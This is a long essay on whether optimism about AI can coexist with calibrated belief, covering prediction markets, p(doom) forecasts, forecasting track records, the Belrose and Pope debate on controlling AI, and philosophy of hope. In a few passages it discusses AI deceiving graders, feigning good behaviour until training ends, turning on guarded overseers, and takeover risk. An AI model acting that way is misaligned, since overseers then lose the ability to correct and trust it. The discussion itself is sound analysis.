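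Yudkowsky also popularised the Litany of Tarski, which he named after Alfred Tarski, the logician who held that the sentence "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white. A person reciting it says that if a box contains a diamond, they want to believe that it does, and if it doesn't, they want to believe that it doesn't. Someone who applies the litany to the claim that advanced AI will kill us would want to believe the claim if it is true, even if they are an optimist, and to disbelieve it if it is false, even if they are a worrier.

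Evenness, one of Yudkowsky's twelve virtues of rationality, means holding welcome and unwelcome claims to the same standard of proof. People tend to accept a claim they like if it is consistent with the evidence, but to reject one they dislike unless the evidence proves it. Yudkowsky warns that when someone looks for flaws only in unwelcome arguments, every new flaw they learn to spot makes them worse at finding the truth. An AI optimist who demands proof of danger but accepts a hunch that things will be fine breaks this rule, and so does a pessimist who does the reverse.

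Yudkowsky's essays on self-deception consider a person who decides to hold a false belief because it will make them happier or more effective. *Doublethink* (2007) argues that such a person could not choose well without first working out what is true, because how much harm a false belief does depends on the facts. They would then have to forget what they had learned, and forget that they had forgotten it. This is a strong argument against deciding to be deceived, but it doesn't prove that people with flattering illusions always do worse.

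### Hanson's betting market

In *Idea Futures*, Robin Hanson complained that people rarely correct for common biases such as wishful thinking and overconfidence, and that experts often gain more from being popular than from being right. He proposed a market in which people would bet on scientific and technological claims, so that wishful thinking would cost them money.

Hanson's "Idea Futures" appeared in the same issue of *Extropy* as More's "Dynamic Optimism". Reboil's *Extropy*, a list of the magazine's contents, places them one after the other in issue 8. Hanson's own list, *Idea Futures Publications*, also places his article in issue 8, dated 1992. More's later statement that his essay ran in issue 6 seems to have been a mistake, as that issue carried his Extropian Principles.

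In Hanson's proposed market, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $1 on each claim. One pays $1 if the claim turns out true and the other pays $1 if it turns out false, so the bank always owes exactly what it has collected. People then trade the coupons separately. If "$1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020" sells for 23 cents, the price implies about a 23% chance of a landing. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can buy, which pushes up the price, and they make money if they are right. People who buy because they want a Mars landing lose money on average to people who estimate the chance correctly.

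Enthusiasts could profit from the scheme if they were right. Hanson told a story about Pat, an unpromising physics student who has an idea for detecting neutrinos. A local expert dismisses the idea, but Pat opens a market on it at 30% and keeps buying. The price falls to 1% after the expert publishes a refutation, climbs again when another student finds a weak step in the refutation, and reaches 98% once experiments support the idea. Pat makes $700,000 on an investment of $20,000. More's dynamic optimist could have done the same, but anyone who was as persistent as Pat and wrong would have lost money. Hanson expected true cranks to end up subsidising more level-headed traders.

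Hanson included nuclear war in a list of objections he hoped to answer elsewhere, and human extinction is a harder case. A coupon that pays out if everyone dies is worthless, because nobody would be alive to collect. Even a trader who thought extinction 50% likely would not pay a cent for it, so the market price would imply no risk.

### Whether anyone can put a number on AI catastrophe

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is the best-known criticism of these probability estimates. It argues that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

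The first is induction from similar past events, known as a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers. For AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these reveals anything about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The record of AI so far doesn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend line through past deaths from AI would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current systems, not the future ones people worry about.

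A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency changes with size, so they can estimate how often very large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on future inventions and political decisions, and nobody has a comparable theory of those.

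That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put the risk at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion.

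Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters who are good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting an AI catastrophe, because the two are so different. They add that errors about rare events barely affect ordinary accuracy scores. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

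These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference between them. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. About 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. About five of these events would happen, while the second forecaster's probabilities would imply ten. The XPT asked only 172 questions, which is still far too few to tell the two forecasters apart.

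Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge that other biases may push estimates down but set these aside, arguing that supporters of restrictive laws cite the high numbers and so must defend them. That may be a fair rule for deciding what a government has to justify, but it fails Yudkowsky's test of evenness as a way of forming a belief.

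They make an empirical claim about these particular forecasts and largely accept that one can give probabilities to unique events. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch objects to assigning such probabilities at all. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he discussed the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving the century. Deutsch contrasted this with Russian roulette, in which players know the possible outcomes and the chance of each. The future of civilisation depends on knowledge that people have not yet created, and anyone who could predict its content would already have it. People in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power or the internet, so they had no view of how likely either was. Deutsch argued that we can't assign probabilities without being able to list the possible outcomes.

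Deutsch's argument rules out confident hope as much as confident fear. He calls himself an optimist, by which he means that people can solve any problem the laws of nature allow them to solve if they find the right knowledge, not that they will find it in time. Like More, he does not use the word "optimism" for an estimate of the odds.

A forecaster can estimate how likely somebody is to discover a proof by a given date without knowing what the proof will contain, even though Deutsch is right that nobody can write out a proof before it is discovered. People can score such estimates afterwards and use the scores to judge whether the forecasts are any good.

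Other defenders of probabilities take the Bayesian view that a credence describes a person's state of information and doesn't have to be based on a long series of similar events. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of this view. This misses much of their argument. They accept that people can have such credences but doubt that a government should impose costs based on them.

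Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, gave a more practical reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that stating probabilities for these events is useful and can help policymakers. Numbers let people track who has been right about AI, and they can be used alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. Decisions also depend on a judgement of probability even when no one states a number. For example, an official who leaves AI development alone because the danger seems remote is relying on a low estimate.

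A reader made a similar point in the comments under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The two had written that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that governments should reject them and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it, and whether a good policy shouldn't also help if the risk is high. These are fair questions, because if estimates are unreliable, the risk could be higher or lower than they suggest, and we have no reason to assume it is low by default.

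Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence behind experts' probability estimates of AI risk. He accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but recommends that policymakers also use other ways of expressing uncertainty. This seems sensible, because a bare "5%" does not show whether it came from someone who has studied the question for years or from someone with no idea.

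### The record on AI progress

People have scored many forecasts of how fast AI would improve, though nobody can score a forecast of extinction. These scores are partial evidence about how well people judge AI risk, because most accounts of catastrophe begin with AI becoming very capable. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on AI benchmarks, standard sets of test problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and their predictions had treated the actual result on a set of competition mathematics problems as very unlikely. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

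The XPT covered more subjects. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and by 2025 the answers to 38 of its questions were known. The organisers published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On four measures of AI progress, the two groups had given these probabilities to what then happened:

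| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One in ten of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 10% should happen, so a low probability for something that happened doesn't prove a mistake. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about 3 in 100,000, but that assumes the results were independent, and they were far from it. A forecaster who misjudged the general speed of AI would have missed on all four, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

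The same people were too hopeful about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated by a factor of more than 30 how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. General pessimism about technology therefore can't explain why they underestimated AI.

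Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their views about extinction. On this evidence, a good short-term record gives no reason to prefer either the people who worry about AI or the people who don't.

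Later forecasts mostly missed in the same direction. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also run by the institute, asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median expert forecast of 60%.

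In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the problems. That does not refute a forecast of 60% by 2040, but such a forecast implies only about a 6% chance each year if the chance is constant. Other forecasts did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd himself had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that as late as the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail.

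The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel again between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). One question was about METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The longest time horizon of any system was then an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of a new Anthropic model.

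Among the 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel who also answered in 2025, both groups raised their estimates of AI's eventual importance, and the superforecasters moved about twice as far. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel's definition required a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

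Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined the forecasts of 421 people, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were slightly too high on a test of fixing software faults, at 88% against 80.9%, and too low on a cybersecurity test, at 62% against 82%. They did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

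Todd finds that only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic about the pace, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted well. This counts against dismissing their promises as salesmanship, although a sales pitch can be accurate for a while without being a reliable way to forecast.

Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would become capable, but this alone doesn't show that they underestimated the danger. The chance of an AI catastrophe by some date is roughly the chance that very powerful AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that such AI would lead to catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gave these 20% and 10%, for a total of 2%. If recent progress persuades her to raise the first number to 60% and she leaves the second unchanged, the total becomes 6%. The benchmark results provide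 no direct evidence about the second number. Faster progress might increase it by leaving less time for safety research, or reduce it if AI does much of that research.

### Where the estimates stand

Current estimates of the danger still range from a fraction of 1% to near certainty, with Yudkowsky close to the top and the XPT's superforecasters close to the bottom. Three-quarters of the 421 people in Epoch AI's analysis gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. The paper's own survey found that many AI experts knew little about the main arguments in AI safety, and that those who knew least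 were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people more concerned, but concerned people also have more reason to learn them.

Experts can take such risks seriously and still expect AI to do more good than harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster and a 70% chance of great benefits could make the same prediction without contradicting themselves.

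People also disagree about which numbers count as optimistic. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which would put their limit near 0.015%.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets'*. Unlike the survey questions, his statement concerns a takeover, which people might survive, and has a much earlier deadline. It also gives no percentage, so listeners could reasonably take "high risk" to mean 15% or 60%.

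None of these positions is better calibrated by default. An estimate of 1% or 20% is miscalibrated if the evidence supports the other. A high estimate is no more rigorous than a low one, and a low one may come from careful work or from wishful thinking. Waiting until the end of 2029 will not settle which estimate was right. If no takeover has happened by then, someone who said 1% will have a better Brier score than someone who said 30%, but there was a 70% chance of that outcome even if the true risk was 30%.

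## Whether an attitude can be chosen without choosing a belief

A forecasting score measures only what people expect. Two people with identical forecasts about AI might live very differently, and only one of them might call herself an optimist. Whether Max More's principle conflicts with calibrated belief depends on what "optimist" means beyond a person's forecast.

### What "optimist" can mean

"Optimism" can mean an estimate, a disposition or a weighting. Someone who puts the chance of AI turning out well at 90% is an optimist in the first sense, and new evidence could give her reason to lower the figure. More's optimism is a disposition, which is meant to leave the estimate unchanged. Optimism as weighting means giving good outcomes more weight, and bad ones less, than their probabilities warrant.

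Weighting shows up in decisions. Suppose an investor can back a project that will gain her $100,000 if it succeeds and cost her $200,000 if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 60%, so her expected result is

0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $200,000 = −$20,000.

If she cares only about the average result, she should decline. But if she acts as though the chance were 75%, the average comes to +$25,000 and she invests. Her forecast is still 60%. If that is accurate, her mistake is the decision to invest, which won't affect her score under any scoring rule because those rules evaluate only forecasts.

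Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of a good AI outcome at 60%, but Ana works long hours on safety research while Ben has given up. They may still disagree about facts. Ana may think the chance is 65% if people work hard on safety and 45% if they don't, with a 75% chance that they will, which averages to 60%. Ben may think the chance is 60% whatever anyone does. If so, they disagree about whether working on safety improves the odds, and they could look for evidence, such as whether earlier safety research changed how companies build AI.

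Suppose Ana and Ben agree about that as well. Ben might still prefer an evening with his children to a tiny improvement in humanity's odds, which would be a difference in values. But if they share their values too, and Ben admits that by his own standards he ought to be working, they have nothing left to disagree about, and the remaining difference is that Ana has energy and Ben doesn't.

More's principle is good advice for this last version of Ben, and disputing the 60% would not count against it. But it is bad advice for a Ben who thinks effort makes no difference. He needs evidence that he is wrong, and telling him to be more positive asks him to change his belief without that evidence.

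### The quarrel over "AI Optimism"

In late 2023, machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope launched a website called AI Optimists. The German novelist Karl von Wendt responded that December with an essay on the benefits and risks of optimism, which he defined as a tendency to weigh positive outcomes above their expected value and negative ones below it. He wrote that a true Bayesian can never be an optimist by this definition, though he was one himself. Twenty publishers had rejected his first book, but he wrote his fourth novel without thinking about its chances, and it became a bestseller. He considered the same attitude dangerous when the possible loss is unlimited.

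Belrose replied that she and Pope used the word differently, to mean a plain belief that alignment is easy, along with a few ethical and political values. Von Wendt granted that the word has several uses but doubted that people can keep them apart. He said that when he wanted to found a company, he convinced himself it would work and gave favourable evidence extra weight without noticing. He suspected that Belrose and Pope had done something similar, and thought people with a balanced view would have added more caveats.

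Another participant rightly objected that von Wendt had switched meanings halfway through, since a balanced look at the evidence can end in a strong conclusion. A doctor who sees no fracture on an X-ray isn't biased just because she says so plainly. Von Wendt had described a real error, but he admitted that he could not prove Belrose and Pope had made it. To find out whether they did, one has to look at their arguments.

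### Why Belrose and Pope thought alignment was easy

Belrose had published the main argument that September in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Parents and animal trainers work on what she called black boxes. They can't see or edit what happens in a brain, so they reward and punish from outside, and even so most children grow up reasonably kind. An artificial neural network is a "white box", because its developers can read and change every number in it. They train it by gradient descent, which repeats one small step a vast number of times:

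new weights = old weights − (step size) × (gradient of the error).

A network's weights are the numbers that determine what it does. The gradient shows how a slight change in each weight would change the error, so each training step moves all the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Belrose argued that a network could hardly hide anything from this process. A secret plan to kill people would be part of the network's computation, and she argued that training would almost surely weaken it, because the plan does nothing to win human approval and gradient descent tends towards the simplest solution that performs well. She also thought GPT-4 was already so well aligned that a substantial improvement was hard to imagine.

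Belrose and Pope extended the case in an essay, "AI is easy to control". They argued that human values are easy for a neural network to learn, so it would become aligned before it could destroy civilisation. Each generation of controllable AI could then help control the next. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered that nobody had ever doubted that a capable AI would work out what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to care. He also thought researchers who studied the inside of these networks would learn how to make them more powerful before they learned how to make them safe. Pope replied that Soares had only skimmed the essay and misread it. He said that "white box" in the essay meant that gradient descent can adjust everything in the network,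 even if no human understands it, and that the essay's claim about values concerned what the network would base its decisions on, not just what it would know.

Pope's reply clears up the misreading, but the argument still has a gap. Gradient descent responds to the training score, and a system that planned to behave well only until training ended would score as well as an honest one. Training would therefore remove the plan only if the plan took up capacity that the network could use to score higher. Belrose assumed it would, but she gave no measure of how strong this effect is.

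Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised other doubts in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Even if alignment had an easy technical solution, he expected some people to build AI with strong aims of its own, whether for money, on principle or just to see what would happen. He also thought the whole argument depended on how developers trained language models in 2023, and he asked Pope and Belrose to disavow it if powerful AI turned out to be trained differently. Belrose denied this in a reply, saying her arguments needed only that developers adjust the network directly, whatever kind of network it was. In the same discussion, another reader questioned the idea that each generation of AI could control the next. The reader thought this would work if every generation reliably made its successor share human aims, but might not if people merely got useful labour out of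 systems they kept under guard, because such systems could turn on them during tasks too hard for a human to check.

Later experience has supported parts of both positions. The forum essay *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* tries to explain why some people became more hopeful. Its author finds current models surprisingly capable and basically trusts them, though mostly because they couldn't seize power if they tried. Many pessimists had expected AI that could transform the economy to have dangerous abilities built in. Language models suggest that AI could transform the economy without those abilities, because much of what they can do comes from imitating people. The author says this makes it more plausible that AI can help with alignment research. It does not show that alignment will solve itself, and the author still considers a p(doom) of 50% reasonable.

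The author also says that this source of hope weakens as reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, becomes more important. Gradient descent still adjusts the system, as Belrose said it would, but she had argued that a hidden plot is useless for winning human approval. When the reward depends on finishing a long task and a system can fool whoever grades it, deception can raise the score, and training will then strengthen it. One reader took some comfort in AI still being bad at long tasks, and guessed that this would take two to five years to change. Agents now often complete day-long software jobs, so there is less reason for that comfort.

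Belrose and Pope gave reasons for their estimate that people could dispute, but calling their group the AI Optimists made this harder. One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that a cheerful, hopeful disposition is generally good, and that people slip from this into thinking it is good to believe doom is unlikely. Another thought it would be terrible for people to build identities around either optimism or pessimism, because beliefs should change with the evidence. A member of the AI Optimists who concluded that the risk is 30% would have to leave the group, or at least embarrass it.

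### Why people can't simply decide to believe

Most philosophers who write about this think people can't choose their beliefs directly. If they could, More's followers could simply adopt a hopeful estimate along with the hopeful attitude. William Alston asked his readers to imagine being offered $500 million to believe that the United States is still a British colony. Most people would want the money but wouldn't know how to make themselves hold the belief.

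Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that the concept of belief itself rules out believing something at will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), he reasoned that a person with this power could believe something whether or not it was true, and would know that she could. She could then find herself with a belief that she also regarded as false. Williams thought this was impossible, because to believe something is to take it to be true.

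Many philosophers reject the second step. Barbara Winters pointed out that a person might be able to believe at will without knowing it. Jonathan Bennett imagined a people, the Credamites, who can sometimes will themselves to believe something and who immediately forget that they did so. Winters defended a narrower claim, that nobody can hold a belief while thinking that it arose and persists independently of its truth. This claim is still a problem for someone who wants to believe in a 95% chance of a good AI future because it will make her more productive, since she can keep the belief only if she loses track of why she adopted it.

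Philosophers who think people can sometimes choose a belief usually point to cases where the evidence is ambiguous. Carl Ginet describes a traveller 50 miles from home who decides to believe that she locked the front door. Blake Roeber imagines someone walking towards a blurred road sign. He argues that at some distance, the evidence supports believing that the sign says "Exit 15" exactly as well as it supports suspending judgement, and the walker can do either.

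These examples are relevant because the evidence about AI risk is at least as ambiguous as a blurred sign. A person torn between estimates of 5% and 20% may be freer to settle on one than to believe that Britain still rules America. Philosophers have written much less about whether people can choose credences than about whether they can choose outright beliefs. Even if this person can choose, the lower number isn't more likely to be accurate just because it is more pleasant. If she can't tell which is right, she could report the whole range.

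### Acting on a premise without believing it

More's argument doesn't depend on people being able to choose their beliefs, because they can act on a claim without believing it. In 1992 the philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman each distinguished belief from acceptance. For Cohen, believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true, and accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do. Accepting a claim is voluntary, like performing an action, so a defence lawyer can accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, whatever she privately feels.

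Bratman added that what a person accepts depends on the context. Philip Pettit's *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004) develops one of Bratman's examples, in which a homeowner has agreed a price with a builder ($100,000 in Pettit's version). Friends advise the homeowner to plan on paying $110,000, and he does so when he chooses furniture and fittings, though he still expects to pay $100,000. If someone offered him a bet on the final cost, he would go back to his real estimate.

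Planning this way can be rational. Suppose he sees a 20% chance of an overrun. Keeping $10,000 in reserve means living with his old sofa for another year, which he counts as a $300 loss. Running out of money halfway through would cost him $5,000 in emergency borrowing, so his expected loss without the reserve is 20% of $5,000, or $1,000. That is more than $300, so the reserve is worth keeping. He acts as if the overrun were coming because being unprepared would be expensive, while still believing that its chance is only 20%.

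Pettit thinks hope works the same way in the opposite direction. On the usual analysis, to hope for something is to want it and to think it possible but not certain. This covers a person who would like someone to invent a life-extending drug before she turns 60 but gives it no further thought. Pettit says she has not pinned her hopes on the drug. To do that, she would have to organise her efforts as if it were coming or had a good chance of coming.

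For Pettit, the hopeful person guards against losing heart, much as the homeowner guards against an unexpected bill. Many people find a 10% chance of success so depressing that they make a poor attempt, or none, and end up with less than a 10% chance. Someone who sets the number aside while she works can give the project "the 10 percent chance it really has". This is a more modest claim than William James's view that confidence can help make a belief true, because her confidence only keeps her from lowering the chance she already had.

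Pettit separates hope from optimism, which he describes as a spontaneous and perhaps unconscious habit of forming rosy beliefs. More's dynamic optimism is mostly hope in Pettit's sense, because its working hypotheses are premises that people accept. But More also calls for self-confidence and positive expectations, which require belief, and nobody can adopt a belief by decision. People need experience that justifies such beliefs, or they have to work on themselves until they hold them.

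The kind of hope Pettit describes has a drawback. He thinks it is a benefit that hope stays steady as the evidence gets better or worse, and he accepts that a hopeful person may ask others not to recite the bad news. He denies that this is self-deception, because she knows what she is doing and can say so, and he seems right. But she can safely refuse to hear evidence only if it would not change what she ought to do. A patient who has already chosen the best available treatment loses little by ignoring the survival statistics. The head of an AI company deciding whether to release a new model could lose a great deal by not hearing about a failed safety test.

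### How an assumption becomes a belief

The distinction between acceptance and belief would settle the matter if people could keep the two apart for years, but there is reason to doubt that they can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers think that people control their beliefs directly, but nearly all agree that people can influence them over time by changing what they pay attention to, what they read and whom they spend time with. Pascal relied on this when he advised people who wanted to believe in God, but couldn't, to start by attending mass.

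More's advice to focus selectively and choose one's company uses the same methods for a different purpose. He wanted these habits to produce energy and action, but someone trying to talk herself into a more optimistic forecast would do much the same things. The habits can change a person's beliefs even if she doesn't intend them to.

Suppose a researcher gives her approach to alignment a 10% chance of working and decides to act as if it had a good chance. She reads mostly encouraging results and works with people who share her enthusiasm. After a year her estimate has drifted up to 30%, although the approach has made no progress that would justify it. The drift makes no difference while she has no other project to choose, but then a colleague offers her a place on one with a 20% chance. She would have moved if her estimate were still 10%, but at 30% she stays, which halves her chance of success.

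Assumptions can also spread within a group. Pettit observes that people who act together often have to act on the assumption that the others will do their part and that the effort will succeed, since nobody would start otherwise. A newcomer may take their confident behaviour as evidence that the effort will succeed, even though they are all acting on the same unchecked assumption.

The homeowner may also come to believe that he really will pay $110,000, in which case he ends up with some money left over. Hope needs closer watching than precaution when the danger is a catastrophe, because hope makes people too confident when it turns into belief, while precaution makes them too gloomy. Bratman's bet suggests that a person can check her hope by asking herself now and then what odds she would take on her project if she had no stake in its success, and comparing the answer with the one she gave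 a year ago. She can also decide in advance where her hopeful premise applies. It may help her get through a bad week in the laboratory, but it should not influence a decision about whether to release a system to the public.

### Crawford and the optimism of the will

Several writers have argued that choosing optimism as an attitude doesn't conflict with calibrated belief. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history and philosophy of technological progress, distinguishes two kinds of optimism in The Roots of Progress essay *Descriptive vs. prescriptive optimism*. Descriptive optimism is the expectation that things will go well, which Crawford bases on the facts of each case. When he wrote the essay, he was mildly optimistic about efforts against the coronavirus and fairly pessimistic about American politics. Prescriptive optimism is the decision to work for good outcomes whatever the prospects,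 which he considers an internal choice. A person who expects a bad outcome can still make that choice, and Crawford thinks such prospects call for grit and fighting spirit. His motto, "pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will", comes from Romain Rolland and Antonio Gramsci.

This is More's distinction between a factual belief and a commitment, without the positive expectations that More went on to include. But Crawford does not fully separate the two either, since in the same essay he calls prescriptive optimism "a belief about the nature of life, intelligence, and agency", and such a belief could be false. If he means that effort usually makes a difference, he and the resigned Ben disagree about a fact.

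In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer is more open about needing a belief. He compares complacent optimism to the feeling of a child waiting for presents, and conditional optimism to that of a child thinking about building a treehouse. The second child reasons that if she can get wood and nails and persuade some friends to help, they can make something good. Her optimism consists of a conditional belief that could be false, since the branch might break even if her friends come to help.

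Crawford's distinction shows that someone can work cheerfully for a good future without fooling themselves, but it doesn't help them decide what to work on. An engineer who wants to build AI faster and a campaigner who wants to halt it can both be prescriptive optimists, each working hard for the outcome they think best. They disagree about descriptive matters, such as how likely the technology is to escape control.

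### Bostrom's separation of the goal from the forecast

Bostrom (2003) wrote in *Transhumanist Values* that "Transhumanism does not entail technological optimism." A transhumanist in his sense can therefore want the movement's goal and still think it unlikely. He thought that future technologies could do immense good, but that people could also misuse them to cause enormous harm, up to the extinction of intelligent life. He also mentioned wider inequality and the slow loss of things that are hard to measure, such as close human relationships.

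This is sound, since wanting something is different from expecting it, but it doesn't address More's principle, which concerned how to pursue such a goal as well as whether to have one. Pursuing Bostrom's goals also requires estimates. He wanted the technology soon, because about 150,000 people were dying every day without having had access to it, and he called safety from existential risk the most fundamental requirement of the project.

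At the death rate he cites, about 55 million people die each year, or 0.9% of the six billion alive at the time. Assuming that the technology would prevent all of these deaths and that only people already alive count, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.9 percentage points. Counting future generations would make the threshold much lower. Two transhumanists with identical values could therefore disagree about whether to delay if they had different estimates of how much a year would reduce the risk.

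### Drexler's participants and spectators

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, goes further than either and argues that people who want to influence the outcome should stop discussing the odds. In *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*, which he describes as fragments of an abandoned project, he writes that "odds are for spectators". Spectators trace events forward from the present and debate how likely each result is, while participants start from the result they want and work backwards to what it requires, as an engineer designs a bridge without first estimating whether it will exist.

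Drexler then applies this to superintelligence, which he assumes is coming and which people must be able to steer, "or nothing else matters". In every future worth planning for, then, people have steerable superintelligence and can use it on their other problems. One of these is software security, since a superintelligent system might exploit any flaw in any program. The remedy would be software mathematically proven to do what it should. Writing such proofs for all the world's important programs looks hopeless today, but very capable AI may make it manageable.

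The reasoning relies on conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another. Suppose there is a 40% chance that people will learn to steer superintelligence. If they do, they have an 80% chance of securing the world's software, and if they don't, a 5% chance. The overall chance of secure software is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.35.

If nothing matters without steerable AI, secure software is worthless in the 60% of cases where AI can't be steered, so a planner needs the 80% figure, which assumes that it can. Someone who sees only the 35% may decide that the problem isn't worth the effort. Drexler is right that using the 80% isn't optimistic, because the planner is preparing for the case in which her work will matter, without predicting that steering will succeed.

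The main objection is that people need odds to choose between options. A bridge engineer choosing between two designs wants to know how likely each is to fall down. Drexler can't avoid odds either, since he writes that, given steerable superintelligence and good policies, the chance of solving many problems "will be substantial".

His best reply is that participants need far fewer odds than spectators suppose. If failure is worth nothing, the value of a plan is

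(chance of success under the plan) × (value of success under the plan).

If neither of two plans changes the chance of success, that chance doesn't affect which plan is better, so people can choose between them without agreeing on p(doom). Two designs for secure software might be an example.

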